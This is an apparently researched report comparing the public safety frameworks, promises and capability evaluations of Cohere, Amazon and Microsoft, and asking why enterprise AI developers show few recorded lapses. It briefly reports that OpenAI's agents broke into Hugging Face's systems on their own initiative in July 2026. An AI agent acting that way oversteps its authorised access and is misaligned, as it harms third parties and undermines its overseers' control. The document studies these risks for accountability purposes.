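# Why AI developers that sell to businesses show few recorded safety lapses

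## Business-focused AI developers and what counts as a safety lapse

Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft build artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell them mainly to other organisations, such as banks, hospitals and government departments. All three have publicly promised safety measures, such as checking a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Outsiders have documented few cases in which any of them broke such a promise. Journalists and campaigners more often accuse OpenAI, Google and other firms with famous chatbots of breaking their promises.

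Companies that sell to businesses may take fewer risks. They may also promise less in public, reassure their customers in private and have fewer people watching them, in which case few recorded lapses would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

In this report, an *enterprise developer* is a company that builds AI models and sells them mainly to organisations. Its customers are often *deployers*, organisations that put a model into a product or workplace.

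### What the three companies sell

Who can see what a model does in a business depends largely on how the business gets access to it. Over an application programming interface (API), the customer's software sends requests to a model that someone else runs, and whoever runs it can in principle inspect the traffic. In a cloud marketplace, a cloud company acts as a middleman, hosting models from several developers and billing for their use. In a private deployment, the model runs on the customer's own servers or private cloud, where the developer cannot see its use. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download and run. The developer then cannot see most of the use, but outside researchers can test the model without asking permission.

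Cohere, a privately held Toronto company, is the closest to a purely business-focused developer. It sells only to companies and governments, according to a wire report of late October 2026 in Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, and its selling point is that customers keep control of their data and need not depend on the big American clouds. Customers can run its main models, the Command family, in a public cloud, in a private cloud or on their own machines, as Inc. Russia described in September. According to the October report, Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, is leading a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, and the other investors include the Canadian government and the chipmaker Nvidia. Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The combined firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according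 to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*. By November the merger was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

Amazon has mostly hosted other companies' AI. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) described its main value to the industry since ChatGPT as running data centres for leading AI companies such as Anthropic. Its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs Bedrock, a marketplace with models from several developers. AWS counted more than 300,000 active Bedrock customers in October 2026, according to *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (Valora Analitik, 2026).

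Amazon also builds its own models, and on 1 December it released Ergo, a large model for programming and for carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Customers can call Ergo through Bedrock or download the weights and run it themselves, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon says that on Bedrock it stores no prompts or outputs from Ergo and its operators have no access to the machines. Banks will like this, but it also means Amazon may have trouble noticing afterwards if Ergo does something dangerous for a customer, unless an automatic filter catches it as it happens.

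Microsoft sells both its own AI models and other companies'. It owns a stake in OpenAI, offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and has built them into its assistant, Copilot, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* (October 2026). On 17 November it announced seven in-house models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Programmers can use the coding models through GitHub Copilot. MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which finds and patches software vulnerabilities, will be available only inside Microsoft's own products, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft is initially limiting the cybersecurity model to a small group of customers,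 and that it will license model weights to customers who want to adapt them. This licensing falls somewhere between private deployment and open weights, because customers hold the parameters but the public does not.

None of the three firms fits the label perfectly. Microsoft has a consumer version of Copilot, and its newest image model is the default in Bing Image Creator, which the public uses. Amazon has Alexa, the voice assistant in its household speakers. OpenAI and Anthropic, on the other side of the comparison, sell to businesses too. OpenAI's models have been on Bedrock since June 2026, with JPMorgan Chase among the buyers, according to Valora Analitik. Customers in regulated industries can now run Anthropic's Claude inside their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Having business customers therefore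 can't by itself explain the three firms' clean records, since OpenAI and Anthropic have many as well.

Hosting another company's model also makes it less clear who is responsible. If a bank buys an OpenAI model through Azure and the model misbehaves, the relevant public promise may be OpenAI's or Microsoft's, or there may be none.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of public promises matter most here because many companies made the same ones and outsiders can compare them. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in 2024. All three enterprise developers discussed here signed the commitments.

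The White House text contains eight promises. Signatories would:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- give outsiders a way to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop means, such as watermarks, of marking AI-generated sound and images;
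- report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and what they are unsuitable for;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with society's largest problems.

Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as publishing a report on a model's limits, but not others. For example, nobody can say at what point a company has failed to "prioritise" research. Where the text refers to particular models, it covers only models more powerful overall than those on the market when the companies signed.

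Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen original signatories. Ten are based in North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six are Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The sixteen repeated most of the White House practices almost item for item. They also made a more demanding promise to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how a company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models, before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

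The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Many companies use a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt. The Seoul text also allows other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk or limits on where a model may run. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot bring the risk below its own threshold.

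These promises have no legal force of their own. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) noted the day after the summit closed that some observers had already criticised them for this. Two clauses in the text matter even more for companies that sell to businesses.

The Seoul commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Whether a given enterprise model qualifies is often debatable. Amazon (2026) markets Ergo as a frontier open-weights model. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo solved 65.4% of an internal set of software tasks, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but it scored 74.2% to Opus 5.5's 71.3% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. Microsoft's coding and cybersecurity models are specialised, so on a literal reading they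 may fall outside the definition however capable they are. A company that stays slightly behind the leaders, or builds narrow tools, could therefore take none of the steps in the commitments and still comply with them.

The other clause lets a company withhold details that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information, if the harm would be out of proportion to the public benefit. The company should still share those details with "trusted actors", including its home government. The rule is reasonable, but by design it keeps some of the evidence out of public view. Cohere's home government, Canada, is now also an investor in the company.

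### Lapses, incidents and records

People use "safety failure" to mean several different things, and mixing them up makes comparisons between developers misleading. A *lapse* is a failure to do what the company publicly promised on safety, whether or not anyone was harmed. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anyone broke a promise. If a developer promises a test report with every model and skips one, that is a lapse even if nobody is harmed. If a hospital's AI tool drops a drug allergy from a patient's notes, and the developer never promised anything about accuracy, that is an incident but not a lapse.

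In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was plainly an incident, but classifying it as a lapse also requires finding a public promise that OpenAI's conduct broke.

A *recorded lapse* is a lapse that an outsider has documented in public, such as a journalist, a regulator, or a body that issues a *scorecard*, meaning a published grading of several AI companies on the same criteria. A plain list can also document a lapse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were missing from that list about ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. This is decent evidence of six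 lapses, though not proof, because a company may have published something that METR doesn't count as such a policy. IBM sells chiefly to businesses, so this kind of evidence does sometimes include enterprise developers. Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft are all among the twelve. Cohere published its framework on 11 February 2025 and linked it to Seoul (Cohere, 2025), but METR found capability thresholds only in Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks, not in Cohere's.

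The definition of a lapse covers only public promises, which biases it in favor of enterprise developers, because they make many of their assurances in contracts. If a developer falsely assures a bank in a contract that its model has passed certain tests, the bank has a grievance and perhaps a lawsuit, but the false assurance doesn't count as a lapse. The definition is still the right one for this question, since a public record of broken promises can only contain promises that the public knew about.

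### What each explanation predicts

The lower-risk explanation is that enterprise developers have fewer lapses because they are more careful or do less that is dangerous. This is plausible because a bank's lawyers read the contract, the seller knows who its customers are, and a model that sorts invoices needs no virology capability. If the explanation is right, these firms should still show few lapses when examined as closely as OpenAI. Court cases and independent security tests should reveal few undisclosed failures, and the firms' models should be less capable in dangerous areas or have tighter controls.

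The lower-visibility explanation is that enterprise developers fail at least as often as other developers, but the public seldom hears about it. If so, one would expect their public promises to be few or vague, with the details in documents that only customers see. Failures should surface late, and more often through a customer or a security researcher than through the developer. Recorded lapses should also rise when scrutiny rises, even if conduct stays the same.

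A clean record at a company that nobody examines could mean that the company has few lapses or that its lapses go unrecorded. The main test is whether closer examination turns up more lapses. The number of lapses may also not reflect risk, because a lapse is a broken promise, and a company that promises nothing has no lapses, however reckless it is.

### Counting recorded lapses

It helps to write down the steps by which a failure ends up on the record:

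**recorded lapses = checkable promises per release × releases × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes public**

A promise is checkable if an outsider with the right information could tell whether the company kept it. The failure rate is the share of checkable promises that the company breaks. The figures below are invented and do not describe a real company.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
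| Checkable promises per release | 5 | 2 |
| Releases | 8 | 4 |
| Occasions to fail | 40 | 8 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 25% |
| Failures | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that a failure becomes public | 75% | 25% |
| Recorded lapses | 3 | 0.5 |

Firm B breaks its promises two and a half times as often as Firm A but has a sixth as many recorded lapses. Firm B's figure of half a lapse is an average. If each failure and each disclosure is independent, Firm B has about a 60% chance of having no recorded lapses, while Firm A has about a 4% chance.

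More scrutiny alone would not correct this. If Firm B had the same 75% chance of exposure as Firm A, its expected total would rise only to 1.5, still half of Firm A's, because it made so few promises on so few releases. If it also matched Firm A's promises and releases, the total would reach 7.5 and its worse conduct would be obvious. A Firm C with the same chance of exposure, promises and releases as Firm A, but which broke only one promise in sixty, would average 0.5 recorded lapses, the same as Firm B does now. The total alone therefore cannot distinguish a very careful firm like Firm C from a careless one like Firm B.

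Of the four factors, the failure rate belongs to the lower-risk explanation, while the number of checkable promises and the chance of exposure belong to the explanation that lapses are less visible. The number of releases could belong to either, because a company that releases few powerful models exposes the world to less danger but also gives observers fewer chances to find lapses.

The formula simplifies the real process. Some promises, like the Seoul deadline for a framework, fall due only once and have to be counted as a single occasion. The chance of exposure also varies widely between promises. Anyone with a web browser can notice a missing document, but if a company skips a safety test during training, outsiders will probably learn of it only if an employee talks. Two firms with the same number of promises can therefore have very different odds of getting caught.

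## What Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft have promised in public

Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft made their most specific public promises in the safety frameworks they wrote after the Seoul summit. Amazon and Microsoft each name abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Cohere declines to name any and explains why.

### Cohere

Cohere sorts the risks of its models into malicious use, such as help with cybercrime or the sexual exploitation of children, and harm from ordinary use, such as a CV-summarising tool that disadvantages one group of job applicants. It also lists attacks on its own systems, including theft of a model and tampering with training data.

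Cohere then rates example harms by how likely and how severe they would be in a workplace. Discrimination by the CV tool rates high on both. Writing malware rates high to very high for severity but low for likelihood, because employers usually control what staff may do with company software. Cohere adds that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. The low likelihood rating for malware seems right for a bank's staff, but it is less convincing for someone who opens an account to misuse the model. Cohere evidently expects a few such people, since it monitors for malicious prompts where it can see the traffic and cuts off abusive accounts.

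Cohere sets no capability thresholds for things like autonomous research or help with biological weapons. It argues that research on whether these abilities will arise and cause real harm is immature and often doesn't explain clearly how the harm would happen. It says that research on biological risk focuses on whether a model gives people access to information, and neglects everything else an attacker would have to do. It also says this research doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Cohere wants better methods, and meanwhile limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

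Both complaints have some force. The first leaves the size of the risk uncertain, but that is a poor reason to omit it from a document about severe risks. The second is a reason to design a threshold well, and Amazon's threshold for weapons already counts only the help a model gives beyond existing tools such as internet search. Cohere could have argued that its models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon and published tests to prove it, but its framework contains no such argument.

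Events can also change which risks meet Cohere's own standard. When Cohere published the framework in February 2025, an AI agent breaking into another company's systems on its own initiative might have sounded speculative. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, so autonomy is now an observed risk. Cohere called the 2025 text a first version that it would update. Its announcement page mentions no later version, which is weak evidence that none exists.

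Cohere considers a model ready for release when tests show "no significant regressions" compared with previously launched versions, a standard it calls a "bright line". The rule applies to every significant new version and stops a company from trading away safety for performance in one large step.

It is a poor guard against severe risks, though. If the old and new models both refuse 99 out of 100 harmful requests, there is no regression. But if the new model is much more capable, the one answer that gets through is much more useful to a criminal. Cohere also doesn't define "significant". If five releases in a row each refused one request fewer, failures would rise from one in 100 to six, and Cohere could call each step insignificant.

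At Cohere, the team that builds the models runs the final evaluation, and the chief executive has delegated the final decision to the Chief Scientist. Customers may run their own further tests. Cohere says outside specialists try to break into its software before major releases, and that it publishes each model's capabilities, limitations and evaluation results. It also publishes new models' scores on benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text.

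### Amazon

Amazon sets three thresholds, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research. A model reaches the weapons threshold if its instruction would enable someone without expertise to reliably produce and use such a weapon. It reaches the cyber threshold if it would help a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The research threshold is the hardest to reach, because the model would have to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

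Amazon tests a new frontier model in two stages. First it tries to find the limits of what the model can do, using automated benchmarks, expert attackers and, in some cases, uplift studies, which are controlled trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Then, if the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. If they fall short, it promises not to deploy the model until it has better ones.

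At Amazon, the testing team must report any model over a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make the final decision. Amazon also promises to publish information about the safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model, but sets no minimum amount.

Amazon's promise covers only deployment, while the Seoul commitments also rule out further developing a model that stays above its threshold. The gap matters most for automated AI research, because a company could use a model to speed up its own research without releasing it to customers.

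Several of Amazon's safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, run on its own servers. Customers who download an open-weight model like Ergo don't need to use them. Amazon says it also trains models to resist customers' attempts to undo safety training. If this works, the protection would remain in the downloaded weights.

### Microsoft, before and after February 2026

Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025 and a revised one a year later, with the same basic procedure. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with hard general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model with frontier-level results then gets a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. It must bring a high or critical rating down to medium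 or lower, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't.

The "high" level is where Microsoft's extra duties begin, so it is the fairest comparison with Amazon's thresholds.

| | Amazon's threshold | Microsoft's "high" level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | A non-expert could reliably make and use a weapon | An expert gets meaningful help with a novel threat, or a person with some scientific training gets it with a known one |
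| Cyber attacks | A moderately skilled person could find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them | A person of low to medium skill gets meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
| Autonomy and AI research | The model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models | The model can do several days' worth of general human work alone, or most coding tasks as well as an expert |

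Microsoft's duties start at a lower level of capability than Amazon's for weapons, and at a much lower level for autonomy. Microsoft would require further review and safeguards for a model that gave a chemistry graduate serious help with a known weapon, but Amazon might not, because the graduate isn't a complete novice. On autonomy, Amazon's research threshold resembles Microsoft's "critical" level, which is one step above the level where Microsoft's duties start.

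In both versions, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make the final decision, based on a written recommendation that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. Microsoft promises to publish each model's capabilities, limitations, risk rating and relevant evaluations, though it may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

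Microsoft's current *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy as the 2025 version. The two differ mainly in what Microsoft tests and how often.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that get the first screening | Those that Microsoft optimises for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Those that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU AI Act and the California and New York acts, and models that Microsoft substantially retrains |
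| Dangerous capabilities tracked | Weapons, cyber attacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, for material changes |

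Some of these changes are improvements. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft itself judged which models it was optimising for frontier capabilities, whereas outsiders can hold it to a legal definition. The new rule on retraining also covers other companies' models if Microsoft uses more than a third of the original training compute to train them further, but it doesn't cover an OpenAI model that Microsoft only hosts. Microsoft has also committed to modelling how specific attacks would unfold, and it now looks for new kinds of risk through open-ended testing.

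Other changes weaken Microsoft's promises. A model in service for two years after its first deeper assessment would have had at least three more under the 2025 text, but might have none under the current one, and Microsoft decides what counts as a material change. The screening tests still recur every six months, which limits the effect of this change. Microsoft has also set no levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, saying only that it is researching how to evaluate them, so for now no test result in either area could lead to a "high" rating.

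Microsoft's 2025 version defined a frontier capability as a jump beyond the best existing performance in one area, or better-than-frontier performance in most areas. Under a literal reading, a model that equalled its best rivals could have skipped the deeper assessment, although the Seoul commitments cover such models. Microsoft dropped the definition in 2026 without replacing it.

### How the three compare with other companies

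In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks that companies had published. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

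The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and what measurements would show that it had exceeded that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. These are the scores for the three enterprise developers and some of their better-known rivals.

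| | Cohere | Amazon | Microsoft | Median of all twelve | xAI | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% | 33% | 34% |
| Identification | 7% | 11% | 7% | 16% | 22% | 22% | 32% | 26% |
| Analysis | 5% | 16% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Treatment | 12% | 23% | 28% | 21% | 5% | 27% | 38% | 41% |
| Governance | 7% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 35% | 49% |

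All the companies do badly by the standards of aviation. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

Cohere has the lowest total score. It scores 0% for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and 10% for its rules on deciding whether to release a model, where Amazon and Microsoft both score 75%. But its 75% for explaining how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity is the highest of all twelve companies, and it scores 43% for openness about evaluation results, compared with Amazon's 21%.

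Amazon and Microsoft score at the median, two points below Google DeepMind and two above xAI. Cohere promises less than the consumer-facing developers, while Amazon and Microsoft promise less than OpenAI and Anthropic but about as much as Google and xAI. If critics accuse Google of more lapses than Amazon, the difference between their frameworks is too small to explain much of that gap.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure only documented promises. A company could score low because its document is short, despite careful internal practice, or score high with a good document that it ignores. They check whether a process exists, not how good it is, so even a threshold too high ever to be reached earns marks. The grading involves judgement, although they published their reasons for every score. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati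 company that came third with 24%.

Microsoft's score is also out of date, because the quoted passages come from the 2025 version. The current text would probably score higher on modelling attacks and searching for new risks, but lower on how often Microsoft evaluates its models, where the old text scored 75%.

### Whether Cohere kept its Seoul promise

Cohere presents its framework as part of its Seoul commitments, which required risk thresholds as well as a published document.

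Cohere arguably complied. The Seoul text allows thresholds based on where a model runs, and Cohere rates risks by where customers use its models. It sets a limit that a model must not exceed before release, says who enforces that limit, and published on time. If Cohere's models don't match the most advanced ones on the market, the commitments may not apply to them.

The case that Cohere hasn't met the Seoul commitment on thresholds is stronger. The Seoul thresholds are meant to mark a level of severe risk, whereas Cohere's bright line marks a change from the previous model. If the previous model already posed a severe risk, an equally dangerous successor would pass. Cohere also describes setting thresholds for catastrophic risks as other companies' approach and explains why it chose a different one. Stelling and colleagues found no risk thresholds in the framework, no required level for safeguards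 and no statement of how much risk Cohere would accept. Cohere would have a good defence if it argued that its models fall outside the commitments, but it doesn't argue this, and it called its document a frontier model framework.

So Cohere probably broke part of a public promise, in a document that anyone can download. Yet Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that fulfilled their commitment to publish, and METR's list of safety policies includes Cohere's. Both were checking whether a framework exists, so a company can pass even if its document lacks the main thing it was supposed to contain.

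Even the simpler test gives different results depending on who applies it. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a framework and never published one. They don't name IBM or Samsung, although neither company is on METR's list of published policies. IBM may have published something that one group counts and the other doesn't. If not, careful researchers overlooked a lapse by a company that sells mainly to businesses.

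### Whether a vague promise can be broken

Stelling and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. A more cynical version of the argument is that a vague enough promise can't be broken at all. Someone can record a lapse only by showing that a company's conduct contradicts its words, which is rarely possible when the words fit almost any conduct.

The three frameworks contain both kinds of promise. In this selection, the brackets give what an outsider would need in order to check.

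| | An outsider could check | No outsider could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Publish each model's evaluation results and limitations (a web browser) | Release only models with no "significant" regression |
| | Publish new models' scores on benchmarks such as BOLD (a web browser) | Make sure models meet "the highest standards" |
| | Have outsiders test security before a major release (the testers' report) | Constantly improve its practices |
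| Amazon | Publish information on the safety evaluation at each frontier launch (a web browser) | Apply "appropriate" safeguards above a threshold |
| | Test every frontier model's dangerous abilities before deployment (internal records) | Use tests as close to the thresholds "as possible" |
| | Revisit the framework at least once a year (internal records) | Update the framework "as necessary" |
| Microsoft | Publish each model's risk rating (a web browser) | Deploy only if the benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
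| | Publish material changes to the framework within 30 days (the date of adoption) | Apply "state-of-the-art" safeguards |
| | Repeat the screening tests at least every six months (internal records) | Research how to evaluate loss of control, with no deadline |

Most of the promises that anyone can check with a web browser are promises to publish something. Nearly all the decisions that would matter most in a dangerous case, such as whether the safeguards are good enough, are in the last column. Cohere's checkable promises concern documents, bias and security, and checking them would not reveal a failure to control a severe risk. Cohere has made no specific promise about biological weapons that it could break.

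Even vague promises usually rule some things out. Nobody can say exactly how much help counts as "material uplift", but any reader of Amazon's framework would call it a breach if the company released a model without safeguards that reliably talked novices through making nerve gas. Vague wording therefore hides small and medium failures much better than large ones. A company with vague promises and no recorded lapses has probably avoided a public disaster, but we can't infer much more than that.

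xAI's record is the best evidence in both directions. Its framework scored 16%, below Amazon's and Microsoft's, and Stelling and colleagues found it heavily hedged. That didn't protect xAI when it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, anyone could see that they were missing, and the press reported it. One checkable promise was enough to produce a recorded lapse at a company with a weak framework.

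Vagueness about thresholds did protect xAI. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, from August 2025, had none. If xAI had kept the thresholds, critics could have pointed to them and asked what safeguards it had put in place when Grok 4 exceeded them.

Consumer-facing companies also make their wording vaguer. Google DeepMind replaced a numerical threshold, such as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, with one about "substantially accelerating" it. Companies have a growing incentive to do this, since California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework. They can also have good reasons, because the science is young. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning which tests work.

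When Microsoft dropped its promise of deeper assessments every six months, it reduced the number of lapses that could be recorded, as xAI's deletion did. Skipping one of these assessments would have been a lapse in 2025 but might break no promise now. Microsoft recorded the change in a public log and explained that it was following emerging industry standards. Critics can therefore object to the weaker promise, but their objections aren't recorded as lapses.

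## How much risk these firms take

If Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft have few recorded lapses because their risk is lower, their models should be weaker than the leaders' in dangerous areas, their published safety tests should confirm this, and workplace use should prevent much of the remaining misuse.

### How capable the models are

Microsoft's main in-house reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was behind the best models when it came out in June 2026. Microsoft AI admits in its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), that the model "does not lead the field". The report compares the model's scores with those its rivals had published.

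| Benchmark (% correct) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, and Microsoft apparently has too. Its AI chief claimed in October that one of its models beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Amazon's Ergo was well behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on one of Amazon's coding tests and slightly ahead on another. Cohere doesn't say in its framework how its models compare with other companies' models.

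All these figures come from the companies selling the models, which choose the benchmarks and test conditions. The figures probably still support the broad conclusion that Microsoft and Amazon were some way behind the leaders for most of 2026, because a company has no reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

Cybersecurity is an exception. In July Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding security flaws. It works inside MDASH, a system in which more than 100 AI agents look for, confirm and fix vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*. Together they scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of finding real flaws in large codebases, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*. That was 12 points above Anthropic's Mythos model.

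MDASH earned that score with both Microsoft's own model and GPT-5.4, which gets the hardest cases. Microsoft's model does about 95% of the work, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), or 90% of the tasks, according to The Decoder. A company can therefore build middling models and still sell a system with frontier-level abilities in a dangerous area.

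Lagging behind the leading models also makes a model safer only while it is still too weak to be dangerous. The thresholds in Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks stay the same as the leading models improve. If those models can already help a novice make a weapon, a company that is a year behind will have the same problem a year later. Benchmarks in coding and science can't show whether a model has become dangerous, so companies run separate tests for dangerous abilities.

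### What Amazon found when it tested its models

Amazon has published the results of such tests for two models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covers what was then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) followed six months later. Both teams work at Amazon, and both concluded that the model they tested was below all three of the company's thresholds and safe to release.

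For weapons, they started with automated tests of biology and chemistry. The scores below are from the 2026 evaluation.

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (WMDP-Bio) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice (WMDP-Chem) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
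| The same kind of task with written answers (BioLP-Bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (Virology Capabilities Test) | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Both of the newer models beat expert virologists with internet access, who average 22.1% on the last of these tests. This doesn't put either model over the threshold, because fixing a failed experiment is only a small part of making a weapon. But it is evidence against the idea that models sold to businesses lack dangerous knowledge because their customers don't need it. General training on large amounts of text seems to produce this knowledge whoever the customers are, though Amazon presumably didn't set out to sell a virology assistant.

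Amazon then brought in Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, to test Nova Premier on 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering a biological agent. Three experts scored each answer independently. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer. Amazon reports a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts marked about 72 of the 120 questions this way.

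The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory.

Amazon's researchers write that external reviewers agree the model "remains safe for public release", but the findings they report are narrower. Nemesys found that the model had one of the ingredients for crossing a threshold, and METR, the other reviewer, assessed only automated AI research.

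Nemesys ran a much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the weapons threshold overall, but that participants planning a radiological attack did meaningfully better on the scientific and technical parts of the plan when they had the model's help. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on the topic.

This is the best evidence in either evaluation that Amazon's process works. An outside test found a problem, and Amazon fixed and disclosed it when it could easily have reported only the overall result. However, Amazon doesn't say how large the improvement was, or whether it repeated the study with the new filters. The same fix wouldn't protect downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Ergo.

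Amazon measured its models' hacking ability with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier had more security knowledge than its predecessor but solved no more challenges. Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova 1.0 Pro, mostly on easy challenges, and often needed step-by-step guidance. Amazon's testers also tested Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, a set of practice networks for security professionals, first alone, then with extra context, then with a person helping. They found a marginal benefit in cloud security and concluded that the model wouldn't enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit valuable new flaws.

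Amazon names no outside reviewer for the hacking tests in either evaluation. Its own security teams tried to get Nova Premier to write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities, and judged that the model passed. An outside opinion would have been especially useful because hacking is the only one of the three areas in which AI agents have already attacked a real company.

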